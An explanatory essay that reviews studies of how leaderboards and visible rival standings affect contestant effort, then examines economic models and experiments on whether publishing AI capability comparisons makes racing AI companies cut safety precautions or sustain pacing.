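Theory alone can't settle whether people work harder when they know how they compare with their rivals. Online contests offer some of the best evidence, because the platform records every attempt and experimenters can show the standings to some contestants and hide them from others.

Kaggle is a website where companies and public bodies offer prizes for accurate predictions, such as identifying species of plankton from photographs. Lemus and Marshall (2021), in *Dynamic Tournament Design*, studied 57 of its contests, which on average offered about $30,000, lasted 82 days and attracted 894 teams. Each team can submit many sets of predictions. Kaggle scores each set on part of the test data and immediately posts the score on a public leaderboard, but it uses the rest of the data for the final ranking. The two scores are almost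 perfectly correlated, but competition at the top is so close that the team leading the public leaderboard at the end won only about half the time.

### How teams responded to the leaderboard

Teams that fell behind were more likely to leave the contest. Lemus and Marshall found that being one standard deviation further behind the leader made a team's latest submission 2.8 percentage points more likely to be its last. Among teams with scores in the top quarter, the gap made almost no difference.

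When someone clearly beat the previous best score, total submissions fell by about 2% soon afterwards. Teams that eventually finished in the top ten submitted about 5% more, while the others submitted about 4% less. Strong teams may have tried harder in response, but the difference is partly a result of sorting teams by their final rank, because a team that gives up when a rival pulls ahead is unlikely to finish in the top ten.

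These patterns also can't show what teams would have done without a leaderboard, because every Kaggle contest in the data had one. Lemus and Marshall therefore built a model of the contests and removed the leaderboard from it.

### A simulation without the leaderboard

In the model, each time a team finishes a submission, it learns what the next one would cost and either continues or leaves for good. Lemus and Marshall divided the teams into two types, strong and weak, according to the scores they tended to produce. They estimated the costs that best explained when teams left, which averaged about $170 per submission. The model covers only teams in the top quarter, on the assumption that the rest weren't seriously trying to win.

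Without the leaderboard, teams still see their own scores but have to guess their rivals'. Each team stops once its best score seems good enough.

| Outcome | Change when the leaderboard is hidden | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All submissions | −21% | 8.8 |
| Submissions by strong teams | −24% | 12.1 |
| Submissions by weak teams | +21% | 15.9 |
| Top score | −1.7% | 0.7 |

(These are differences in logarithms. An exact conversion makes the fall in total submissions 19%.)

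The increase among weak teams could easily be due to chance, and the evidence for the fall among strong teams isn't overwhelming either. The top score changes far less than the number of submissions, probably because the best of several thousand attempts is nearly as good as the best of a somewhat larger number. A leaderboard can therefore raise effort a lot while adding little progress. In about a fifth of the contests, the leaderboard lowered the top score.

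Lemus and Marshall found that the leaderboard increased submissions most when they were expensive relative to the prize. To see why, suppose a prize is worth $1,000 and a team is equally likely to be close to the leader or far behind. One more submission has a 10% chance of winning if the team is close and a 1% chance if it is far behind, so it is worth $100 or $10. A team that can't see the leaderboard values a submission at the average, $55. If a submission costs $70, that team won't make one, but a team that knows from the leaderboard that it is close will.

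| Cost of a submission | Without a leaderboard | With a leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | Always submits | Always submits |
| $30 | Always submits | Submits only if close |
| $70 | Never submits | Submits only if close |

The leaderboard makes no difference at $5. At $30 it discourages teams that would have continued without it, and at $70 it encourages teams that would have quit too early.

The leaderboard also did more to encourage effort when strong teams' scores varied widely. In the example, suppose scores vary so much that even a team far behind has a 4% chance of winning with its next submission. That submission is worth $40 to the team and costs $30, so the team continues wherever it stands, and the leaderboard no longer discourages it.

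Each of these features made a moderate difference in the 57 contests. Raising the ratio of cost to prize by one standard deviation increased the leaderboard's effect by about 3.7 submissions per team, and the same increase in the variability of strong teams' scores added about 4.8. For comparison, teams in the top quarter made 40 submissions on average. Together the two features explain only 17% of the variation in the leaderboard's effect, so they don't predict it well for any single contest.

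### An experiment with students

Lemus and Marshall also ran 44 contests on Kaggle, inviting five students to each. The students had ten days to predict each restaurant's revenue from its distance to a highway, and the winner of each contest received a $50 gift card. Half of the contests, chosen at random, had a leaderboard.

Contests with a leaderboard received about 39 submissions on average, compared with about 8 in contests without one. The difference has a standard error of 7, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The best score was also higher by 0.057, or about 30% of the average best score, with a standard error of 0.022. About the same number of students took part with and without a leaderboard, so the extra submissions came mainly from students submitting more often.

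This is weaker evidence for leaderboards than it seems, because students in the other contests received no feedback at all, even about their own scores. A student who can't tell whether a change has improved a prediction has little reason to submit another. The experiment therefore shows that some part of the feedback matters, but not that the part about rivals does. The lack of feedback about students' own scores may also be why the effect was so much larger than in the simulation, where teams always knew theirs.

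### Your own score and your rivals' scores

The difference matters for AI because companies can already test their own systems. *Performance Feedback in Competitive Product Development* (Gross, 2017) examined both kinds of feedback in 4,294 logo design contests, usually run by small businesses. The average prize was $295. While a contest was open, the business could rate each design from one to five stars. Designers saw their own ratings and how many rival designs had received each rating.

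Ratings helped designers improve. Among those whose first design earned one star, 51% did better with their second if they had already seen the rating, compared with 26% if they hadn't. Low ratings also drove designers away. About 70% of those whose first rating was one star entered no more designs, compared with about 39% of those who received four or five stars.

Designers were least likely to leave a contest when they had about a 50% chance of winning, and more likely to leave when they had almost no chance or had almost certainly won. This resembles the race models in which rivals work hardest when they are level.

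Gross then simulated the contests under different feedback rules. Rating every design publicly reduced participation but produced 5.5 times as many five-star designs as giving no ratings. Most of this gain came from designers learning what the business liked. When ratings affected only who stayed in the contest, the number of five-star designs rose only slightly.

Designers produced even more designs, and more five-star designs, when they could see only their own ratings than when they could also see how their rivals were doing. This result depends on Gross's model of why designers quit, but it suggests that much of a leaderboard's benefit may come from showing contestants their own scores.

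The same doubt applies to forecasting contests. In *The value of feedback in forecasting competitions*, Athanasopoulos and Hyndman (2011) ran an online contest where entrants got instant feedback on a public leaderboard and could revise their forecasts, and concluded that the feedback significantly improved accuracy. KDnuggets' *Kaggle competitions update* (2010) reported that 21 teams in a tourism-forecasting contest on Kaggle had beaten the best method from an earlier academic comparison. The teams may have done so well because they could see which of their own revisions worked, and might have done as well without seeing anyone else's score.

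### When a leaderboard reduces search

Hudja, Roberson and Rosokha (2025), in *Public Leaderboard Feedback in Sampling Competition*, isolated the effect of seeing a rival's score. In their experiment, two players competed for $10 over ten periods. In each period, a player could pay $1 to draw a random score. Scores averaged 8, but a few were much higher. The player with the highest single score at the end won the $10. Players always knew their own best score, and in half of the contests they also saw the best score overall.

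The last period shows how this information affects the choice. A follower's draw is useful if it beats the leader's score, but a leader's draw is useful only if the follower's new draw beats the leader's old score and the leader's new draw beats them both. The table shows what a draw is worth to each player, given what the other does.

| Leader's score | Value of a draw to the follower | Value of a draw to the leader | Who draws |
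|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $4.23 | $1.84 | Both |
| 10 | $2.87 | $0.41 | Only the follower |
| 20 | $0.82 | $0.00 | Neither |

When the leader's score is 10, the follower has a 29% chance of overtaking, which easily justifies spending $1 on a draw. A draw by the leader would change the result only about 4% of the time. In Hudja and colleagues' equations, the leader stops drawing once its score passes 6.4, and the follower stops once the leader's score passes 18.4.

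Without a leaderboard, each player should keep drawing until their own score passes 12.2. A player with 8 points will pay for another draw even if the rival has 20 and the draw will probably be wasted. But a player with 14 points will stop even if the rival has 16, when another draw would have been worth $1.35. Hiding the rival's score therefore adds some draws and prevents others, but in a ten-period contest it should increase the total number of draws.

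The experiment confirmed this with two players and in a second version with four players and a $30 prize. The table shows the total number of draws per contest.

| Contest | Predicted, own score only | Predicted, leaderboard | Observed, own score only | Observed, leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two players | 8.36 | 6.34 | 8.50 | 7.54 |
| Four players | 26.17 | 21.40 | 18.83 | 14.93 |

The leaderboard reduced draws by 11% with two players and 21% with four. In the two-player contests, it also lowered the average winning score.

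Followers searched more than leaders. In the last period of the two-player contests, when the best score was 15 or less, followers drew 63% of the time and leaders drew 20% of the time. Leaders invested more than followers in Kassab and Xie's race, but a follower there couldn't take the lead with one lucky draw.

Hudja and colleagues also found that the prediction reverses if the contest is long enough, because a follower then has more chances to overtake. This may explain much of the conflict with Lemus and Marshall, since a Kaggle team had time for about 65 submissions, compared with ten draws in the laboratory. Costs don't explain the conflict. A draw cost 10% of the two-player prize, while a Kaggle submission usually cost less than 1%, so by Lemus and Marshall's reasoning the leaderboard should have encouraged effort more in the laboratory than on Kaggle.

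The result applies to contests that are short from the start, and it does not imply that followers give up as a deadline approaches. When the best score is 15 or less, the theory predicts that a follower will draw 59% of the time in the second period but always in the last.

Other experiments also found less benefit from leaderboards than the student contests did. Hudja and colleagues describe an experiment by Deck and Kimbrough (2017), based on the contest studied by Halac and colleagues, in which hiding information led to better results. In another, by Ludwig and Lünser (2012), feedback changed when people worked but not how much they worked in total. Gross describes a 2009 experiment by Eriksson and colleagues in which contestants solved mathematics problems. A leaderboard had no significant effect on the number they attempted, but it could lead those doing badly to make more mistakes,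 possibly because they took more risks to catch up.

### Strong and weak contestants

An average effect can also hide large differences between skill levels. *Performance Responses to Competition Across Skill-Levels in Rank Order Tournaments* (Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti, 2016) studied 2,775 contestants in 755 programming contests on Topcoder, which assigned rivals at random. Most contestants performed worse when they had more rivals, but the most skilled performed better. According to a summary by the Innovation Growth Lab, extra rivals made almost no difference to the least skilled.

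That study varied the number of rivals, not whether contestants could see the standings, and it measured performance instead of effort. Still, it suggests that news of stronger competition could motivate the best contestants and discourage those just below them.

A history with the same rivals may have a similar effect. *When Rivalry Backfires* (2025), a study of 16,846 programmers, found that facing familiar rivals improved performance on average but worsened it among the less skilled. AI companies also face the same rivals repeatedly, but rivalry may affect a company's budget quite differently from how it affects a programmer's pride.

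### Would AI companies respond the same way?

The effects in these studies are probably much larger than the effect of publishing one more comparison of AI systems, because a Kaggle team without a leaderboard knows far less about its rivals than an AI company does. But an AI company has only a few serious rivals, so each rival's response matters more. A large AI company that dropped out could change how hard all the others worked, while the other 893 teams in a Kaggle contest would barely notice if one quit.

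Quitting is also easier on Kaggle. A team that quits gives up only its chance of a prize, while an AI company has customers, employees and investors. A company that learns it is behind may therefore be more likely to change its research plans or cut prices than to stop. The Kaggle data are counts of submissions, so we can learn little from them about such responses.

In Lemus and Marshall's model, a leaderboard's effect on effort depends on the cost of an attempt relative to the prize, so the much higher stakes in AI don't by themselves change the result. A large training run is expensive, but nobody knows what winning would be worth or whether there will be a single winner. We therefore can't say whether AI development is more like the $5 row or the $70 row of the earlier example.

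AI development has no agreed closing date, which makes it more like the long contests in which Hudja and colleagues expect a leaderboard to increase search. If the lead also changes hands often, Lemus and Marshall's results suggest a similar effect. But this is only a weak reason to think a ranking might raise effort, because both results assume that contestants who can't see the leaderboard know nothing about their rivals' scores. A company that must impress investors by a certain date may also behave for a while as if it were in a short contest.

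A contest sponsor can adjust the prizes if a leaderboard discourages contestants. *Contingent Prizes in Dynamic Contests* (Lemus and Marshall, 2025) found that prizes that depend on how a contest unfolds can improve results. Someone who publishes AI comparisons doesn't have this option because they award no prizes.

AI companies can also hide their results more easily than Kaggle teams, because they can test a system privately for months before releasing it. A Kaggle team has to post a submission publicly to learn its official score, and Lemus and Marshall found no sign that teams saved their best work for the end. A public ranking of AI systems might therefore change when companies reveal their progress without changing how hard they work, and an observer who counted releases could mistake the change in timing for a change in effort.

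## Does knowing a rival's capability make a dangerous race safer?

In the contests described so far, a competitor that wants to go faster has to work harder. If the technology is dangerous, a competitor can also go faster by taking fewer precautions, at the risk of a disaster that could harm everyone. The two main models of such races hold effort fixed and let each competitor decide only how much speed to give up for safety. We can therefore use them to study whether news of a gap makes research more dangerous, but not whether it discourages research.

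### When the best score always wins

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013; journal version 2016) modelled teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its project has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

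Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − η, where η is the enmity between them. When η is 0, teams don't care who succeeds, and when it is 1, a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

A team can add at most 1 point to its score by abandoning safety, so µ measures how much capability matters compared with taking risks. If µ is 4, a weak team can't catch a strong one even by abandoning safety, but if µ is 0.5, almost any team can win by taking enough risk.

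Armstrong and colleagues compared three situations. With two teams, their results are as follows, with safety never going above 1:

- If neither team knows any capability, even its own, both choose a safety of µ/(2η).
- If each knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety of that capability divided by 1 + η. Weak teams therefore take the most risk.
- If both know both capabilities, the leader chooses a safety equal to the gap in capability divided by η.

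The table shows the chance of a disaster before anyone knows how capable the teams will turn out to be.

| Enmity | µ | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own capability | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

Armstrong and colleagues found that a race is always safest when teams know nothing about capabilities. They called the extra danger from knowing more an information hazard, meaning harm that comes from knowing something true. They write in their abstract that the danger increases the more teams know, but the fourth row is an exception. When enmity and µ are both low, the race is safer if teams know each other's capabilities than if each knows only its own. At an enmity of 0.5, publishing capabilities lowers the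 risk if µ is below about 1.67 and raises it if µ is higher. At an enmity of 1, publishing never lowers the risk.

Publishing becomes relatively worse as µ rises because a higher µ reduces the risk more when capabilities are private. With private capabilities, a reckless team wins only if its rival is weak too, and two weak teams rarely meet when µ is large. But even two very strong teams will cut corners if capabilities are public and theirs are close. At an enmity of 1, raising µ from 2 to 4 therefore cuts the private risk to a quarter of its previous level, but the public risk only to a little over half.

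More competitors also make public information more dangerous, since the top two teams are likely to be closer in capability. At an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 4, going from two teams to five raises the risk with public information from 12% to 27%. With private information, the risk falls slightly, from 4.7% to 4.0%, because the best of five teams is rarely weak.

### When luck matters too

The team with the highest score always wins in this model, which is a strong assumption about research. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept the rest of the model but added luck. They called capability minus safety a competitor's performance. If the two performances are a and b, the first competitor wins with probability

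exp(ma) / (exp(ma) + exp(mb))

This is a contest success function, a formula that turns performance into a chance of winning. The number m, called decisiveness, sets how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. If m is 0, the winner is random. A lead of 0.1 gives a 57% chance of winning if m is 3, 65% if m is 6 and 88% if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the model becomes Armstrong and colleagues' model.

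In that limiting case, suppose enmity is 0.9 and both sides know that the capability gap is 0.45. The leader chooses a safety of 0.45/0.9 = 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50%. If the laggard loses, its expected payoff is 0.05, because the leader succeeds half the time and that success is worth 0.1 to the laggard. The laggard therefore gains nothing by cutting its safety below 0.05. At 0.05 it would match the leader's performance, so the leader would risk losing the race if it chose a safety above 0.5.

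If the gap is only 0.09, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.1, and the risk rises to 90%. If the gap is 0.9 or more, the leader takes full precautions and still wins.

Luck makes the relationship between the gap and the risk less extreme. The table gives the risk of disaster, calculated from the model's equilibrium conditions, when enmity is 0.9 and both capabilities are public.

| Gap in capability | m = 3 | m = 6 | Better performer certain to win |
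|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 63% | 100% |
| 0.09 | 26% | 62% | 90% |
| 0.45 | 18% | 49% | 50% |
| 0.90 | 10% | 17% | 0% |

Luck makes the race safer when the rivals are close, because it reduces how much cutting corners raises the chance of winning. Two exactly level rivals each choose a safety of 2/(mη), so at this enmity they take full precautions if m is below about 2.2. When the gap is large, luck makes the race more dangerous, because the laggard sometimes wins. With a gap of 0.9 and an m of 6, the laggard chooses a safety of only 0.30 and wins 18% of the time.

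### Does publishing capabilities raise the risk?

Before anyone learns the capabilities, we have to average over all the gaps that publication might reveal. Rivals may turn out to be far apart and relax, or close and cut corners. Emery-Xu and colleagues showed that either effect can be larger, depending on decisiveness. They plotted a case with an enmity of 0.9 and a µ of 1.44, in which public information is riskier than private information only when m is above about 6. Solving their equations with the same numbers gives approximately these risks:

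| Decisiveness | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own capability | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% | 28% | 18% |
| 6 | 5% | 43% | 44% |
| 20 | 16% | 49% | 55% |
| Better performer certain to win | 20% | 49% | 49% |

They also proved that a race is never riskier when competitors know nobody's capability, including their own, than when each knows only its own. This has little practical use for AI, since a company can't avoid learning roughly how capable it is.

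In this case publication lowers the risk by about ten percentage points when decisiveness is low (m = 3) and raises it by about six when decisiveness is high (m = 20). The harm disappears in the last row because a µ of 1.44 happens to be almost exactly the value at which public and private information are equally risky in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. With a µ of 4, the risk in that row would be 21% with public information and 8% with private information.

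So the crossing near 6 is not a general threshold. It also depends on the scale used for safety, where 1 is the difference between full precautions and none. Nobody has measured decisiveness on that scale for AI, so we can't say which side of the crossing AI development is on.

Emery-Xu and colleagues suggested that decisiveness is low early in a research field and rises as the route to success becomes clear. In 1939 and 1940, for example, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, American estimates were good enough to forecast how long a bomb would take, and the work had become secret. This fits their suggestion, but war was also a good reason for secrecy. (Their other illustrations include Sputnik and the missile gap.)

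An evaluator that has finished a comparison already knows the gap, so it can consider the effect of publishing that gap rather than the average effect of publishing. Suppose enmity is 0.9, the better performer is certain to win, and the leader has a capability of 1.2. If capabilities stay private, the leader chooses a safety of 1.2/1.9, and the risk is 37%. If the evaluator reveals that the rival's capability is 1.1, the risk rises to 89%. If it reveals that the rival's capability is 0.3, the risk falls to zero. With these numbers, publishing makes the race safer only if the rival has less than about 53% of the leader's capability. Publishing only the large gaps wouldn't avoid the danger for long, because developers would then infer a small gap whenever the evaluator published nothing, as in Aoyagi's tournament.

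### What the models leave out

In both models, only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues considered a race in which the loser's precautions matter too, as they would if several AI companies were testing dangerous systems. Each competitor then gets less of the benefit of its own precautions, so it takes fewer. The risk in the example above rises from 20% to 56% if both sides' precautions count equally, neither competitor knows its own or its rival's capability, and the better performer is certain to win. In their simulations, risk also rose with public information.

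A large capability gap may not be reassuring if enmity is high. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models when countries deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe. A moderately hostile laggard deploys early only if it catches up with the leader. But Emery-Xu and colleagues describe an earlier version of the work as finding that a larger gap raises the risk when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low. An evaluator who announced that one country had a large lead over a bitter enemy might therefore be wrong to expect the laggard to relax.

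Competitors in these models also choose their safety once and can't respond if a rival becomes more careful. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), which models firms that can stop as the danger grows, suggests the opposite about the effect of information. It finds that less timely information pushes firms further into danger.

I take the mechanism more seriously than any of the percentages. If companies can gain speed by cutting corners, learning that a rival is close gives them a reason to do so. The size of that effect for one more published comparison is much less clear, because the models compare full knowledge of a rival's capability with none, and AI companies have partial knowledge.

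### An experiment with safe and unsafe moves

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a race of this kind. They paired participants recruited online as companies developing a technology. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round.

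Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize. Choosing Unsafe also earned a player 1.4 points more than choosing Safe in every round, whatever the other player did. But the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, reaching 10%, 60% or 90% if the winner had chosen it in every round.

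Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected that people would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's general willingness to gamble would predict their choices. But participants chose Unsafe 56% of the time at both levels of risk, and their behavior in a separate gambling task did not predict who would choose it.

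The rules may explain part of the first failure. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the other player always chooses Safe. A player who also always chooses Safe ties and earns 59 points. Choosing Unsafe once wins the race outright and raises expected earnings to 103 points if the maximum risk is 60%, or 99 if it is 90%. The incentive to get ahead is therefore almost the same in both versions.

Fernández Domingos and Han later added the version with a maximum risk of 10%, in which participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time. One figure caption reverses the difference between the two versions, but the summary statistics are clear. The comparison is confounded because they ran this version later and with a different mix of people, about 69% of whom were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% version. The difference was no longer statistically significant in the regressions that controlled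 for nationality and other characteristics.

### Did falling behind make people less safe?

The claim in the paper's title comes from an exploratory analysis, which Fernández Domingos and Han chose after seeing that their predictions had failed. The clearest pattern was that people copied each other. Suppose a player who has just chosen Safe has a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe next. If the opponent has just chosen Unsafe, that chance rises to about 65%, according to the estimates.

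The evidence about falling behind is much weaker. After a round in which both players chose Safe, being one step further behind raises a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 57%. This effect is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out each player's first choice (p = 0.113). After a round in which the player chose Unsafe, the estimated effect is reversed, so players who were further ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe again.

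If the effect is real, it may come from the game's rules rather than a fear of falling behind. Only a winner could suffer a setback, so a player who expected to lose could collect the extra 1.4 points a round at no risk. In a real race, a competitor who is behind and takes risks might cause an accident without ever taking the lead. The setback in this game also hurt only the player who suffered it, while a disaster in the models hurts everyone.

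The main analysis covers 338 participants in 172 pairs, six people short of the full 344, because six pairs contributed only one person each. Some of the gaps come from missing nationality records and a player who dropped out during a race. The paper starts with 340 people who finished, removes two and adds one, which should leave 339, not 338. An error of one person can't matter much, and removing the unfinished race changed almost nothing. I would worry more about the 131 of 471 recruits who never finished, mostly because they ran out of time or failed a test of the rules.

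Every player could see the other's moves, progress and accumulated risk after each round. No group raced without this information, so the experiment can't show whether seeing a rival's position made people safer or less safe overall.

### The same race with language models

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game. They first repeated the analysis of the human data and got almost identical estimates. This confirms the calculation but does not replicate the experiment, because the data came from the same participants.

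The language models differed widely in how often they chose Unsafe. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose it 17% of the time and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 83%, compared with 56% for people. Falling behind had no consistent effect in races with three to five players either. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last, but when the prompt described a risk-loving company executive, those figures were 63% and 50%. GPT-5.4-nano behaved almost the same in every position.

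It is also unclear whether the language models could follow the race. Pham and colleagues tested this fully for only one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules but only 37% of those that required working out the current state of the race. I wouldn't use these results to predict how people or companies would respond to a ranking.

Pham and colleagues identify a problem that also affects the human data. Unsafe moves are faster, so players who often choose Unsafe tend to take the lead. Leaders may therefore look reckless even if being ahead makes people more careful. To separate the effect of being ahead from players' existing tendency to choose Unsafe, an experimenter would have to assign the starting gap at random, as Kassab and Xie did in their patent race, and then hide it from half of the players.

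## Does it help if rivals can see each other slow down?

In the two main models of dangerous races, rivals cannot respond to each other's restraint. Where rivals can respond, a competitor has a new reason to slow down, because its rival may do the same, but only if it finds out.

In an experiment reported in *A Continuous Dilemma* (Friedman and Oprea, 2012), players cooperated much more when they could respond to each other quickly. Pairs played a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. When players could switch at any moment during a 60-second game, the median rate of mutual cooperation was usually about 90%. It was less than half as high when the game had eight separate periods, and close to zero when players chose only once.

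A defector in that game gained no lasting benefit. But a company that secretly works at full speed for six months keeps what it has learnt, so a quick response from rivals may not cancel its advantage.

### A ceiling on the race

*Racing to Ruin* models two firms that develop a technology at the same fixed speed, each until it decides to stop for good. A firm's profit rises with its own progress and falls with its rival's. While either firm continues, both face the risk of a disaster that would end their profits. Once both stop, the risk ends and they keep earning money from what they built.

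For example, suppose a firm's own development raises its profit at a rate of 50% a year, while its rival's development lowers it at a rate of 25% a year. The hazard starts at 5% a year and doubles with each year of development. A firm whose rival has stopped should continue until the hazard reaches 50% a year, which takes 3.3 years. If both are still racing at that point, either can stop and expect the other to see this and stop too, so the race never goes past that point.

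The chance of a disaster before the firms reach this ceiling is 48%. Both would prefer to stop together after 2.3 years, by which time the chance of a disaster is 25%. But if one firm stopped then, its rival would carry on for another year, because it could still gain by pulling ahead. Prompt observation therefore prevents an endless race but doesn't make it worthwhile to stop early.

The ceiling also depends on the assumption that stopping removes the danger. If existing technology remained just as dangerous after the firms stopped, a severe but constant hazard would give them no reason to stop. The ceiling also disappears if firms can restart, as AI companies can after a pause. The threat of restarting could then support either an early stop or a longer race.

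### When each firm waits for the other

When one firm stops, its rival may find out late. Until then, the firm that stopped falls further behind and remains exposed to a disaster caused by its rival.

Suppose the hazard is now constant at 1 per year and the discount rate is 0.1. Under the paper's equations, the race can go on forever only if news that a rival has stopped takes more than 15 years to arrive on average. With faster news the race always ends, but both firms may continue for a while because each would like the other to stop first. AI companies would probably learn that a rival had stopped much sooner than 15 years, so delay by itself seems unlikely to keep them racing forever.

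Delay matters more when firms don't trust each other. Suppose each firm thinks there is only an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop at all. The table shows what four plans are worth to a firm, in years of its current profit. The first two plans assume that a willing rival stops today, and the last two assume that it stops only after seeing the firm stop.

| Average delay before the news arrives | Stop today with a willing rival | Wait for proof that the rival has stopped | Stop first | Race forever |
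|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.86 | 1.18 |
| 1 year | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 3 months | 1.51 | 1.82 | 1.31 | 1.18 |

If it takes four years for a firm to see that its rival has stopped, waiting for proof is too dangerous, so two willing firms can both stop today. They may also both race forever, since neither would stop first. If the delay is one year, waiting is the better plan, so each firm waits for the other to stop and the race continues until disaster. If the delay is three months, a firm can risk stopping first because a willing rival will soon follow.

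As news gets faster, the early stop therefore disappears and then returns. With these numbers, it disappears when the average delay falls to about 2.3 years and returns when the delay falls to about 7 months.

The harmful range of trust is narrow, however. Solving the same equations for other levels of trust shows that faster news can rule out an early stop only if each firm puts the chance of a willing rival between about 7% and 12%. Below about 5%, no news is fast enough to help. (The paper's numbers, used here, break its own condition that the discount rate must exceed 0.25. A rate of 0.3 gives the same pattern, but moves the harmful range to between 16% and 27%.)

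More trust makes a large difference. If each firm thinks there is a 50% chance that the other is willing to stop, and news of a rival's actions takes a month to arrive, two firms that are both willing to stop have at most a 0.3% chance of racing forever. But if either firm is unwilling to stop, disaster follows however quickly the other sees what it is doing.

### Slowing down to a safe speed

AI company leaders who called for restraint in September 2026 mostly proposed pacing, not a permanent stop. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model this choice in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. Two firms can change their speed at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed speed that neither controls. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below the level safety research has reached. Above that level, a disaster can end both firms' profits, and the danger continues even during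 a pause.

Suppose safety advances at 0.6 of the firms' full speed, so 0.6 is the fastest safe pace. Profits respond to progress as in the earlier example, the discount rate is 0.3, and the hazard is constant whenever the leading firm is above the safe level. Both firms start at that level. The table shows what pacing and racing are worth to each firm, again in years of current profit.

| Hazard above the safe level | Both pace | Both race | Which can be an equilibrium? |
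|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 6.7 | 10.0 | Racing only |
| 15% a year | 6.7 | 5.0 | Racing or pacing |
| 25% a year | 6.7 | 3.3 | Pacing only |

The boundaries between the three regions are hazards of 10% and 20% a year. If both firms race instead of pacing, each one's profit grows 10 percentage points a year faster, so racing is better for both when the hazard is below 10%. A firm that slows down alone gives up 20 percentage points of growth because its rival keeps advancing, so it should do this only if the hazard is above 20%. Between 10% and 20%, both firms would prefer that both pace, but neither can bring this about by slowing down if the other will race regardless.

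In the low-risk region, seeing a rival slow down doesn't help, because a firm would race even if it knew its rival would pace forever. The risk is low only relative to profits. A hazard of 5% a year gives a 39% chance of disaster within ten years, but the firms in this model count only their own lost profits. If they also cared about the harm to others, pacing would be easier to sustain.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier too, since firms give up less by waiting for it. If safety research advanced at 0.8 of full speed, the boundaries would fall to 5% and 10%.

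### Progress that rivals can't see yet

Fudenberg and Koh assume a fixed lag, L, between developing a capability and deploying it, to represent how long AI companies can keep a new system private. Rivals see the capability only once a company deploys it, which is also when it starts to produce profit and risk.

If a firm secretly switches from the safe speed, g, to full speed, it gains a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival can respond. With a lag, L, of half a year and a safe speed of 0.6, the lead is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 years of full-speed work. The rival can then switch to full speed too, but it can't close the gap because both firms are moving at the same speed. In the example, the firm that switched first earns profits about 5% higher than in a level race, for as long as no disaster happens.

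A longer lag makes cheating more profitable, so pacing can last only if the lag is short enough. The table gives the longest lag that allows pacing in the example, where firms pace until they see a rival go faster and then race forever.

| Hazard above the safe level | Longest lag at which pacing can survive |
|---|---|
| Below 10% a year | None |
| 10.5% a year | 4 months |
| 11% a year | 8 months |
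| 12% a year | 17 months |
| 15% a year | 4 years |
| 20% a year or more | Any lag |

A six-month lag would therefore prevent pacing only if the hazard were between 10% and about 10.7% a year. Other numbers would give a different range, but the example suggests that transparency about internal systems matters most when firms are close to indifferent between racing and pacing. Even then, transparency only makes pacing possible, because racing is also an equilibrium at every lag.

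Secrecy never helps in this model, whereas it sometimes made the race safer in the models where competitors chose their precautions once. Here a rival's capability is also evidence of whether it kept to the safe pace, because a rival that deploys a system too advanced for that pace must have exceeded it. A comparison of released systems could provide that evidence, but only after the lag and if everyone agreed on the safe pace.

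A lag that is tolerable at the start of a pause may also become too long as the pause continues. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, finds that as computing power grows, a country that breaks the pause can catch up faster, which leaves less time to respond to a secret advance.

### How much of the pressure comes from the contest?

Firms may race because each wants to reach a prize first, or because each ignores part of the danger it creates for the others. Seeing a rival slow down might weaken the first reason without affecting the second. Gan (2026) tries to separate the two in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*.

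In Gan's model, three AI companies each choose a constant share of computing power to spend on making their systems more capable. The sooner a company builds AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, the better its chance of winning a commercial prize. If any company causes a catastrophe, all three lose what they would have earned. The table shows what happens when Gan removes each source of pressure.

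| Pressure on the companies | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Contest and ignored danger to others | 50% | 75% |
| Ignored danger only | 0.33% | 12% |
| Contest only | 3.1% | 33% |
| Neither, under a common rule | 0.06% | 6% |

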